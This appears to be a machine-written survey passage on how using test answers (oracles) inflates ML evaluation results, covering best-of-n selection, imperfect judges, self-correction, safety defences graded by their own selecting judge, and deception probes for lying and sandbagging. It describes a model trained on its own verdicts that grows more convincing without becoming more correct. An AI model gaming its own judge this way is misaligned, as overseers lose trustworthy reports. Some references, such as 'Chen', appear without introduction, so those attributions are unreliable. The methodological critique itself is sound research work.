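A small accuracy gain from using the test answers raises performance gap recovered (PGR) more when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports results for the same large model trained under two supervisors. On science questions, the weaker supervisor scored 64.7% and the stronger one 83.8%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. One point of accuracy therefore changes PGR by 3.5 points with the weaker supervisor and 10.4 with the stronger. With the stronger supervisor, the paper's method raised accuracy over ordinary training from 88.1% to 90.6%, and PGR from 45% to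 71%. A two-point gain from using the test answers would have produced most of that improvement. PGR can also be negative, as on a reading task where one of the rival methods left the large model at 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%, for a PGR of −11%.

Some researchers avoid such ratios for this reason. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) measures how much of a model's ability to recognise an author returns when part of its internal processing is restored. The usual percentage can become very large when the denominator is close to zero, so the main results instead count how often the model again ranks the right text above the wrong one. Percentage reductions in error have a similar weakness, because a small starting error makes the same improvement look larger. In Fowler and colleagues' results, a rise from 95.1% to 99.3% on one programming benchmark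 counts as an 86% reduction, while a rise from 35.8% to 49.1% on another counts as 21%. Averaging the reductions across benchmarks gives 54%, but calculating the reduction from the average accuracies gives 36%.

The choice of baseline can matter even more than the oracle. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) studied majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is used. It tested a program that draws eight answers, accepts the majority answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. On 198 hard science questions, one small model was right 34.2% of the time with a single answer and 36.8% with the program. An oracle that chose the best number of votes for each question reached 48.6%. The program therefore recovers 18% of the gap between a single answer and the oracle. But always voting over 64 answers gives 36.9%,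 so the program is no more accurate than ordinary voting.

The 48.6% is also too high, because the same answers were used to choose the number of votes and to score that choice. Bahuguna estimates that the reachable improvement over a single answer is 10 to 12 points, not the 14 that the oracle shows. With that smaller denominator, the program's share would rise from 18% to between 22% and 26%, which would make a useless program look even better. The share was 0.8% (95% interval −89% to 68%) when it was measured from ordinary voting, on 151 of the questions and with a simpler oracle. Chen therefore argues that a percentage of the routing gap is meaningless unless the baseline and the test procedure are specified.

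### Generous baselines

Researchers sometimes deliberately give the oracle to the competing method but not to their own. If the new method still wins, the result is conservative, because the competing method would score lower without the oracle and the true lead would probably be larger. Readers who take a tie to mean that the two methods are equally good will underrate the new one, because the competing method needed the test answers to match it and would do worse in practice.

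Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, did this with probes that detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. They gave several rival probes their best layer in hindsight. Their own method, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation on the training data and averages the probes from the top five. The scores below are averages over three models and three datasets.

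| Probe | How the layer was chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | Top five by cross-validation | 0.954 |
| Logistic regression | Oracle | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression | Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression | Last layer | 0.918 |
| PLS-DA, which compresses the activations first | Oracle | 0.941 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network | Oracle | 0.919 |

The choice of layer, if anything, understates LayerMix's leads over PLS-DA and SAPLMA. LayerMix nearly ties with oracle logistic regression, but a user without labels for choosing a layer might take the middle one, where logistic regression scores 0.941, or 0.013 less than LayerMix. Lee and colleagues correctly interpret the near-tie as a sign that LayerMix can do without the oracle.

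Cross-validation might achieve the same with a single layer. The paper's results for different numbers of layers have a row for a single layer chosen by cross-validation, but the row is labeled "oracle" and its scores are identical to the oracle's. If those scores did come from cross-validation, it chooses a layer that performs as well as the one chosen using the test answers, and averaging five layers adds only 0.002. If the scores were copied from the oracle, the paper doesn't show how well the simplest rule that doesn't use the test answers performs.

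LayerMix's own score is also in some doubt. According to the method's description, LayerMix selects layers using only the training data, which makes the selection held-out. But an appendix reports a rerun with "stricter" nested cross-validation, whose estimates differed from the standard ones by up to 0.010. Lee and colleagues call this difference negligible. A difference of 0.010 is small compared with LayerMix's lead of 0.036 over the last layer, but it is five times LayerMix's lead over the oracle.

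The paper's title also claims that simple probes suffice, and the oracle helps the method that the paper favours. Logistic regression scores 0.952 at the oracle layer, while the best of the more elaborate designs built to test the claim scores 0.890. Logistic regression would still win by 0.051 at the middle layer, so the oracle does not decide this comparison. In a separate test, a small neural network tied with logistic regression at 0.952. Both used the same oracle layer, so most of the inflation should cancel out, although that layer suited logistic regression best.

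Giving a rival method the best layer doesn't guarantee that its other settings are good. Lee and colleagues also tested the rival methods with the same regularisation as LayerMix, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. A last-layer probe called SEP rose from 0.889 to 0.921, and logistic regression at the oracle layer rose from 0.935 to 0.957. LayerMix scored 0.960, so its lead over logistic regression at the oracle layer was 0.003, compared with 0.025 when the latter had weaker regularisation.

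## Selecting and correcting individual answers with the answer key

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use test labels on every item. If evaluators use the answer key to choose among a model's n answers, a question counts as solved whenever at least one answer is correct.

### Coverage

For n independent answers from one model, each correct with probability p, the earlier formula for an oracle that keeps any correct answer becomes

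1 − (1 − p)^n.

Coverage, or pass@n, is the probability that at least one of n answers is correct. A model that is right 20% of the time has a coverage of 59% with four answers and 97% with 16, although each answer is still only 20% likely to be right.

Coverage grows more slowly on real benchmarks, because some questions are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed 128 competition mathematics problems that the model Llama-3-8B solved 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. For example, if a model solves half of its problems 54% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is also 27%, but it can't solve more than 50% of the problems with any number of attempts.

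With many more attempts, coverage on these problems reached 98%, meaning that nearly all of them had at least one correct answer among the attempts. The accuracy of majority voting over the same model's answers stayed near 43%, so a user without the answer key would have found a correct answer less than half the time.

Coverage fairly measures what a model can produce. It also fairly measures performance when users have their own reliable checker, as with formal proofs that a computer can verify. Without such a checker, treating coverage as performance gives an oracle result, because the answer key is needed to pick out the correct answers.

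### What an imperfect judge can reach

A deployed system has to replace the answer key with a judge that makes mistakes, such as a set of software tests or a second language model. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the result. Suppose a sampled answer is correct with probability p, and the judge accepts a correct answer with probability τ (its true positive rate) and a wrong answer with probability f (its false positive rate). Then a sampled answer is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the judge accepts a sampled answer, right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p).

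The system keeps a random answer from those the judge accepts, and fails if there are none. The judge accepts at least one of n answers with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, and an accepted answer is correct with probability a/s. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is therefore

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n).

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s. Further samples give the judge more correct answers to accept, but also proportionally more wrong ones.

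Before the judge sees an answer, the odds that it is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by τ/f. Taking more samples doesn't multiply them again, which explains the ceiling. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a judge drawn at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of correct answers (τ) and 50.7% of wrong ones (f), so its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.84. If a model is right 20% of the time, an answer this judge accepts has a 31% chance of being correct.

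The table applies the formula to such a model. The last column assumes a much stricter judge that still accepts 93.1% of correct answers.

| Answers sampled | Answer key | Judge that accepts 50.7% of wrong answers | Judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 59% | 31% | 53% |
| 16 | 97% | 31% | 81% |
| 64 | 100% | 31% | 82% |

The gap between the key and the lenient judge grows from one point to 69, so a best-of-64 score computed with the key is a much worse guide to real use than a best-of-4 score. When there is only one answer, a judge can only lower the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to choose. Iyengar found that filtering a software-repair system's only attempt through a judge lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

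Asking more judges helps only if it lowers f relative to τ. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine verdicts rather than one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Final accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes were less alike, and nine verdicts added between 1.2 and 4.8 points, depending on the number of answers.

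Many systems keep the highest-scoring answer instead of a random acceptable one. The highest accuracy they can reach then depends on how often the top-scoring answers are right. One score that combines many judges reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for simply accepting or rejecting answers. On GPQA, the same score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single verdict.

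A judge's error rates also depend on the model it is judging. Iyengar compared the original tests of a programming benchmark with a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A team that measures its judge's false positive rate on one model and then upgrades the model may be relying on a rate that no longer holds.

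### Five programs for each problem

How much of the oracle's gain remains therefore depends on the selector. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) compares several selectors. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and every selector chose from the same five. The comparison covers 2,888 cases, where a case is one problem in one of three runs.

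| How the program was chosen | Solved | Gain over the first program | Cases fixed | Cases harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.33% | – | – | – |
| Smaller language model from another family | 74.31% | 1.97 points | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a language model | 75.03% | 2.70 points | 80 | 2 |
| Language model from the same family | 75.83% | 3.50 points | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 8.14 points | 235 | 0 |
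| Answer key | 84.07% | 11.74 points | 339 | 0 |

A paper that used the answer key to pick the best of five answers would report a gain of 11.74 points. Picking with the two language models achieved 17% and 30% of that gain, and picking with the generated tests achieved 23%.

Public tests recovered 69%, but they are close to being part of the answer key. They come with each benchmark problem, while a person who asks a model for a program usually has no such tests. Hu therefore calls this selector a partial oracle, not a fully deployable method. An audit of whether the public tests overlap with the official scoring tests covered only 50 of the 1,055 problems. The 2.70 points from generated tests better indicate what testing can do when nobody supplies the tests.

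Hu breaks each gain into four parts. A case is recoverable if the first program is wrong but one of the other four is right. Coverage, which here has a different meaning from pass@n, is the share of cases in which the selector has any usable evidence at all. Quality, q, is how often the selector picks a correct program when the case is recoverable and there is evidence. Harm, h, is how often it replaces a correct first program with a wrong one when there is evidence. Together they give

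gain = P(recoverable and evidence) · q − P(first program correct and evidence) · h.

Even a low harm rate can offset much of the gain from corrections, because it applies to many more cases. The first program was already correct in 2,089 cases, while only 339 cases were recoverable. The same-family model fixed 58.7% of the recoverable cases (199) and spoiled 4.69% of the correct ones (98). Without those losses, its gain would have been 6.9 points instead of 3.5. A harm rate of 9.5% would have eliminated the gain.

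The 58.7% and 4.69% count every case, including any in which the selector had no evidence and kept the first program. Hu calls them effective rates to distinguish them from q and h. The distinction matters for the generated tests, which harmed only 0.10% of the correct cases but in most cases gave no basis for choosing a program. The model produced usable tests in 77% of cases, and at least one program passed them in 36%. Otherwise the system kept the first program.

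When the generated tests did give a verdict, it was often wrong. Hu compared the verdicts on 14,440 programs with the official labels. Public tests agreed with the labels 93% of the time and generated tests 53%. On a correlation scale for yes-or-no verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, public tests scored 0.825 and generated tests 0.248. Before the experiment, Hu predicted that generated tests would beat language-model selectors. They beat the smaller model but scored 0.80 points lower than the same-family model, a difference that could be due to chance.

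Some pools of answers leave a selector almost no room to improve accuracy. On GPQA, all five answers were the same in 88% of cases, and only 18 of 594 cases were recoverable. The same-family selector fixed five of these but replaced 15 correct answers with wrong ones, so it scored 1.7 points lower than using no selector. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a similar loss in a much smaller test, in which a judge chose among four answers to each of 30 questions. The judge chose a correct answer to three questions, compared with four for the first sample and six for a majority vote.

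Hu therefore recommends measuring the oracle gap on a small labelled sample before building any selector.

### A judge that agrees overall and still picks badly

Developers often validate a judge by checking how well its scores correlate with trusted ratings. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this can mislead. GPT-5 scored four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. But selecting responses with this judge gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

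Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts tend to get better responses than others, and both the judge's scores and the reference ratings reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference ratings. These differences don't help a selector choose, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27.

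Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, with an average quality of 0.74, even if the score correctly marks the prompt as easy.

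Asking the judge to directly compare two responses reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. This result comes from 7,000 pairs, including 500 easy ones that set a normal response against a deliberately unhelpful one. The improvement did not carry over consistently to choosing the best of four responses.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also found that judges' accuracy on pairs overstates their accuracy at selection. They copied records and reports from AI research agents, inserted a known error into each copy, and asked judges to identify the original. Accuracy fell when the judges had to find the original among four to seven flawed copies instead of comparing it with one. Some drop is inevitable because more options give a judge more chances to choose wrongly, but best-of-n selection has the same difficulty.

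The 21% is not directly comparable with Hu's percentages. Landesberg's baseline is a random choice among responses from different models and set-ups, while Hu's is the first program written by a single model. The oracles also differ. Landesberg uses stored ratings of response quality, which the study takes as given, and Hu uses tests that a program passes or fails.

### Self-correction that stops at the right answer

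Some evaluations also use the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer for mistakes, and answers again. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from this loop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced gains in two of them to a stopping rule. After each round, the program checked the answer against the key and ended the loop if the answer was right.

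Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with this rule, then again with the model deciding whether to keep its answer. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

| Model and test | First answer | Key decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
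|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row with the answer key and fell in every row without it. In Hu's terms, the stopping rule sets harm to zero. The loop never revises a correct answer and gives each wrong one up to two more attempts, so accuracy can't fall however poor the revisions are.

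Random guessing would also score well under this rule. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, twice if necessary, would correct half of them and reach 87.9% accuracy. The self-correction loop reached 89.7%, so nearly all of its 13.9-point gain could have come from using the key to decide when to try another answer.

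Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct, a judgement the key had supplied.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended this criticism to a larger body of work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024. They class any method that needs the correct answers as unrealistic. One such method, RCI, used the answer key to decide when to stop. An experiment with Reflexion, another such method, compared each answer with the key and gave the model the result as feedback.

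They also found that some gains came from a weak starting point. In some studies, the first prompt didn't ask for a harmless response, and only the revision prompt asked the model to remove harmful content. These studies can't show whether the revision helped or whether including the missing instruction from the start would have been enough. *Self-Refine*, a well-known 2023 paper, gave the model faulty instructions or examples for some first answers and proper ones for the revisions.

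After setting these studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, for instance, a player combines four given numbers to make 24, and anyone can verify a solution by doing the arithmetic. Self-correction also worked when a model could get feedback from running its code or from another reliable outside source. The finding applies to the models of that period, which were much weaker than today's.

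Developers can also train models to correct their own answers without the key at run time. Kamoi and colleagues report that this worked when fine-tuning used large amounts of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. SelFee used 178,000 examples of feedback written by ChatGPT, and another project collected 100,000 from people. These methods need labels or a stronger model during training, but the finished model revises its answers without either. Using labels this way is legitimate as long as they do not include the test answers. Comparing the revised answers with the first ones is fair only if the model that writes the first answers receives comparable training, which some studies neglected.

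Removing labels from training as well is riskier. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without seeing the key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the model's verdicts as judge did not inflate.

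### When the judge that selects also grades

Measuring Zhou's training with the judge would have given a result of 94%. Safety research can have the same problem because it often has no answer key. To measure how often a model responds harmfully, researchers usually ask a judge model to label its replies. If a defence uses the same judge to pick the safest of several replies, the judge becomes the oracle because it selects the replies that it will later grade.

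The formula for an imperfect judge shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model replies safely to a harmful request 40% of the time. A judge accepts 95% of safe replies and 30% of harmful ones, so it accepts 56% of all replies. The defence draws three replies and returns one that the judge accepts, or any of the three if the judge accepts none.

| | One reply | Best of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
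| Replies that are safe | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Safe according to the selecting judge | 56% | 91% | 35 points |
| Safe according to a separate judge with independent errors | 56% | 71% | 15 points |

If the selecting judge also does the scoring, the measured figure is the probability that it accepts at least one of the n replies, 1 − (1 − s)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows. The true figure levels off at about 68%. Scoring with a separate judge that has the same error rates does not inflate the gain. In this example it understates the gain, because the judge's errors shrink the measured difference between safe and harmful replies.

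Real judges' mistakes are not independent, so a separate judge may make some of the same mistakes as the judge used for selection. Zhou tested this by showing the trained model's wrong answers to judges from other model families. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel that required three judges from different families to agree still accepted 55%. Zhou reports that the pattern also appears without training, when a system uses the judge for best-of-n selection in code and competition mathematics.

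Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's worked much better, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. This works for arithmetic, where the judge can solve the problem and compare results. The equivalent for a harmful request is less clear, because many different replies would be safe.

Zhou also shows that the inflation can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting them. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning and the model was right 84% of the time, the gap between verdicts and accuracy after training was nine points instead of 74. By the same reasoning, a shared judge can overstate safety most for models that often behave unsafely, where evidence that a defence works matters most.

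*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how a reported advantage changes when outside experts do the grading. It examined programs that turn a question into a query in the database language SQL. The program writes 50 queries, groups those that return the same result, and uses the share of queries in the largest group as its confidence. Researchers can use either the benchmark's single database or a larger suite of databases to group the queries, and either one to judge whether the final query is correct.

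In all 16 combinations of four confidence scores and four models, the score looked better when the databases used to form its groups also supplied the correctness labels. To test whether the advantage was real, two SQL experts judged 1,028 answers without seeing the scores or the automatic labels. For one model, XiYan-32B, under the suite's own labels, confidence based on the suite had an AUROC 8.3 points higher than confidence based on the single database. Under the experts' labels, the lead was 1.53 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.3). For the other model, Kwai-32B, the lead fell from 9.2 points to 6.96 and remained statistically significant.

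An improvement measured with a shared oracle may therefore still be real, but readers can't tell from the reported score alone whether it resembles XiYan's result or Kwai's. The study concerns confidence scores rather than the selection of safe replies, but both have the same weakness because the process that shapes the method is also used to judge whether it succeeded.

Some researchers use one method to select replies and another to grade them. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built AlignBeam, a defence for specialised models that have lost some of their safety training. A small, well-behaved model influences the first words of three candidate replies, and a judge selects the least harmful one. Chawla and colleagues grade the results by searching for standard refusal phrases, without using the judge. The average refusal rate across five models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose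 from 38.1% to 91.5%.

Phrase-matching avoids circularity, but it measures refusal rather than harm. For one undefended model, it counted 16.9% of replies as refusals, while the benchmarks' own judges rated 49.1% as safe, because they counted incoherent text as harmless. The selecting judge's contribution to AlignBeam's results is also uncertain, because Chawla and colleagues write in one place that the version without a judge achieves about 80% of the safety gain, and in another that removing the judge leaves refusals of harmful requests unchanged or slightly higher.

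*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) applies the same separation to methods that limit how closely a model reproduces protected text. The study's scoring model never judges an output that it selected, and two other models compare the results. A separate judge can still be unreliable. When the order of the texts was reversed, one of the two models gave the same verdict on only 29% to 37% of pairs, compared with 78% to 85% for the other.

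Using several judges shows how much a safety result depends on the grader. To defend against attacks spread over a long conversation, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state, before replying, whether they will comply or refuse. One version learned from a simple rule that compared the stated decision with the known purpose of the conversation, and the other from the verdicts of a judge, HarmBench-13B. Six judges then graded the replies.

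The judges' verdicts differed greatly. On the AdvBench conversations, one judge rated the judge-trained version of Qwen3-8B safe 74.4% of the time, and another rated it safe 99.4% of the time. This version beat the rival defence MUSE-D by 2.5 points under the main judge but lost to it by 4.7 points under a different one. On a Llama model, another rival defence was within a point of the rule-trained version under the main judge but 62 points behind it under the strictest judge.

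On Qwen3-8B, the rule-trained version came first or second in all 25 combinations of five additional judges and five benchmarks, while the judge-trained version fell outside the top two in nine. Ma and colleagues describe all five judges as held out from training, but this is true only for the rule-trained version, because one of the five, HarmBench-13B, had supplied the training signal for the judge-trained version.

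None of these studies directly measures how much results are inflated in safety filtering when the same judge selects and grades the replies. Chawla and colleagues do not report how AlignBeam's own judge would have graded the replies it selected, and Ma and colleagues used a judge to train their model, not to choose among its replies. The evidence for this inflation comes from work on mathematics, code and database queries. To measure the inflation for a safety filter, researchers could have the selecting judge, a separate judge and people grade the same replies, once with a single candidate per request and once with several.

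## Choosing the probe and the layer on test data

Evaluations of probes usually use the test labels to choose a layer or a training prompt for a whole dataset, rather than an answer for each item. But a team that trains hundreds of probes can still pick the best of hundreds of test scores.

### From activations to an AUROC

Like Bajwa and Poesio, Natarajan and colleagues trained their deception probes on simple facts that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction. They presented each fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as a reply from the language model Gemma 2 9B. They fitted a logistic regression, a classifier that weights and adds up the activations, to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. They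 then ran the probe on the model's own replies in ten deception datasets and computed an AUROC for each dataset.

Every step involves a choice that could raise the final score.

| Step | Choice | Options in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model | Wording of the honest and deceptive instructions | 57 pairs |
| Supply the replies | Which facts to use | 12 sets of facts |
| Read the activations | Layer | 20, 25 or 31, out of 42 |
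| Read the activations | Token positions | Five rules, such as the first five tokens or all but the last five |
| Fit the probe | Regularisation | Tuned, with a penalty of 1 working best |
| Report a result | Which probe to present | One for all datasets, or one for each |

Leaving regularisation aside, these options allow 10,260 probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of them and measured how much each choice contributed to the differences in AUROC. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token rule 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

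An oracle gains most from the choice that causes the widest spread of scores. In this study that choice is the training instructions, although people who discuss probes tend to worry about the layer. The oracle gained little from choosing the layer, but Natarajan and colleagues compared only three layers, all between the middle of the network and three-quarters of the way through. Their comparison therefore doesn't measure how much a team would lose by choosing a very early layer.

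### Three scores on ten datasets

After this analysis, Natarajan and colleagues fixed the layer at 20, kept the facts and the token rule the same, and varied only the instructions. Sixteen of the instruction pairs target particular kinds of deception from a published taxonomy, such as white lies, concealment and forgery. Seven are controls for behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking, and the other 34 express honesty and dishonesty in different words. They compared three ways of choosing among the resulting probes.

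| Probe | How it was chosen | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | Taken from earlier work | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets | On 150 labelled validation items | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy probe for each dataset | On the test labels | 0.797 |

Choosing a better single probe therefore gains 0.032 over the default, and using the test labels to choose again for each dataset adds another 0.076.

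The validation items came from only three of the ten datasets, AI Liar, Convincing Game and Instructed Deception. The 0.721 therefore reflects held-out selection for those three and transferred selection for the other seven. The seven include a dataset on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and all five datasets from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Convincing Game is also of little use for telling good probes apart, because the default probe already scores 0.984 on it.

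AI Liar raises a smaller problem. The paper lists 54 samples for it, and the validation set uses 50. If the 54 include those 50, only two honest and two deceptive samples remain for the final score. These form four honest-deceptive pairs, so the AUROC can take only five values if no scores are tied.

The increase from 0.721 to 0.797 thus combines two changes. Each dataset gets its own probe instead of sharing a single one, and the choice of probes uses the test labels of all ten datasets instead of labels from three. Choosing each dataset's probe with held-out labels from that dataset would separate the effects of these changes, but the paper doesn't report a score for this. It also says in one place that the single probe was chosen "without using taxonomy", which leaves unclear whether the taxonomy probes were candidates. If they weren't, the two scores also come from different pools of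 candidate probes.

The average hides large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Default probe | Best taxonomy probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |

The top three rows supply more than half of the total gain over the default, and the largest gain, on lies about known facts, supplies 30%. On that dataset, the default probe ranks the replies backwards. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so most of the gain there comes from correcting the direction. That correction requires labels, as it does for CCS. The dataset also contributes heavily to the paper's other headline figure, a gain of 20.5%. The gain of 0.108 is 15.7% of 0.689, so the 20.5% is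 probably an average of ten separate percentages, including 86.3% for this dataset.

Luck accounts for some of the oracle's lead. The dataset on known facts has 84 honest and 125 deceptive replies, and an AUROC near 0.70 on a set this size has a standard error of about 0.036. If 16 probes were equally good and made independent errors, the best score would be about 0.06 too high. But the probes' scores were correlated, with an average correlation of 0.85 among six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, and between 0.5 and 0.6 within two other groups. If the errors in AUROC had a correlation of 0.7, the inflation would fall to about 0.035, and real differences in quality between the probes would reduce it further.

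### Could a user choose the right probe in advance?

Natarajan and colleagues claim that a user who knows which kind of deception to expect could reach the ceiling of 0.797, and they offer two pieces of evidence for this.

For the first, they randomly split each dataset in half, found the best of the 16 taxonomy probes on one half, and checked its rank on the other, repeating this ten times per dataset. The chosen probe ranked first on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top three in 67%, compared with about 19% by chance. Because several of the probes are nearly interchangeable, a probe that doesn't rank first may still score almost as well as the one that does.

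This is good evidence that the probes really differ, but the results are more stable on some datasets than on others. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.99 on Instructed Deception, where the same probe came first every time, but only 0.20 on the doubling-down dataset, which shows the second-largest gain in the table. Luck therefore probably contributed more to the doubling-down score of 0.727 than to the other scores.

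The split-half test chooses the probe using labels from the same dataset, so it tests held-out selection and can't show that anyone could choose the probe in advance. Reporting the mean AUROC of the chosen probes on the second halves would have made the test more informative, because readers could have compared that mean with 0.797.

A user who did have such labels would do better to train a new probe on them than to choose among probes trained on facts about whales. Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, and its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Such a probe may rely on quirks of one dataset and fail elsewhere. But the result shows that 0.797 is an upper limit only for choosing among the existing probes, and that the case for using them depends on users having no labels from the situation they care about.

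The second piece of evidence concerns those users. Natarajan and colleagues generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception by telling the model to engage in the behaviour or to avoid it, using instructions worded differently from the training ones. They then ran every probe on every dataset. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types expected by chance, and it beat the default probe for 12.

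So knowing the type of deception helps, but in half the cases at least three other probes did better than the matched one. The matched probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery reached AUROCs of 0.989 to 0.999, but many other probes also scored well on those datasets, so these scores are little evidence that matching helps. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a general intention to deceive. The synthetic data also resemble the training data more than real cases would, since in both the model receives an explicit instruction to behave in a named way.

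Probes may really differ in what they detect. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson ordered to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully. The default probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on outright lies classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to a conflict with the assigned role, while the other probe may respond to whether the statement is correct.

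Explanations like this are easier to find once the scores are known. On lies about known facts, the probe for giving a convenient answer under pressure did best, which fits the dataset's design, but the probe for outright lies also did well and would have fitted too. On sandbagging, the concealment probes did best, but someone choosing beforehand could as reasonably have picked the probe for partial truths or for outright lies. A direct test would assign a type of deception to each of the ten datasets from its description, before anyone had seen a score, and report the mean AUROC of the matching probes. Without that test, the caption to the main results goes too far in saying that the synthetic experiments "confirm" that users can reach the ceiling by choosing a probe in advance. The abstract uses "suggest", which fits the evidence better.

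### Two evaluations that repeated the choice

Two other studies first chose settings on test data and then repeated the choice on validation data, which measures the effect directly.

*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds classifiers that people can read. Each one uses logical operations such as AND and OR to combine about four features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that turns activations into thousands of separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. A rule for spam might require a feature for promotional offers and the absence of one for personal greetings. The paper tests the classifiers on 24 tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and grammar.

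In an early version of their analysis, they used test accuracy to choose the number of candidate features for each method. They later made the choice again using 100 validation examples per task. In the table, Search, Compile and Train are three ways of constructing a rule, and a gate is one logical operation.

| Method | Accuracy, chosen on test data | Accuracy, chosen on validation data | Change |
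|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary probe | 84.06% | 83.84% | −0.22 |
| Probe on all SAE features | 82.60% | 81.66% | −0.94 |
| Search, up to 10 gates | 82.06% | 80.77% | −1.29 |
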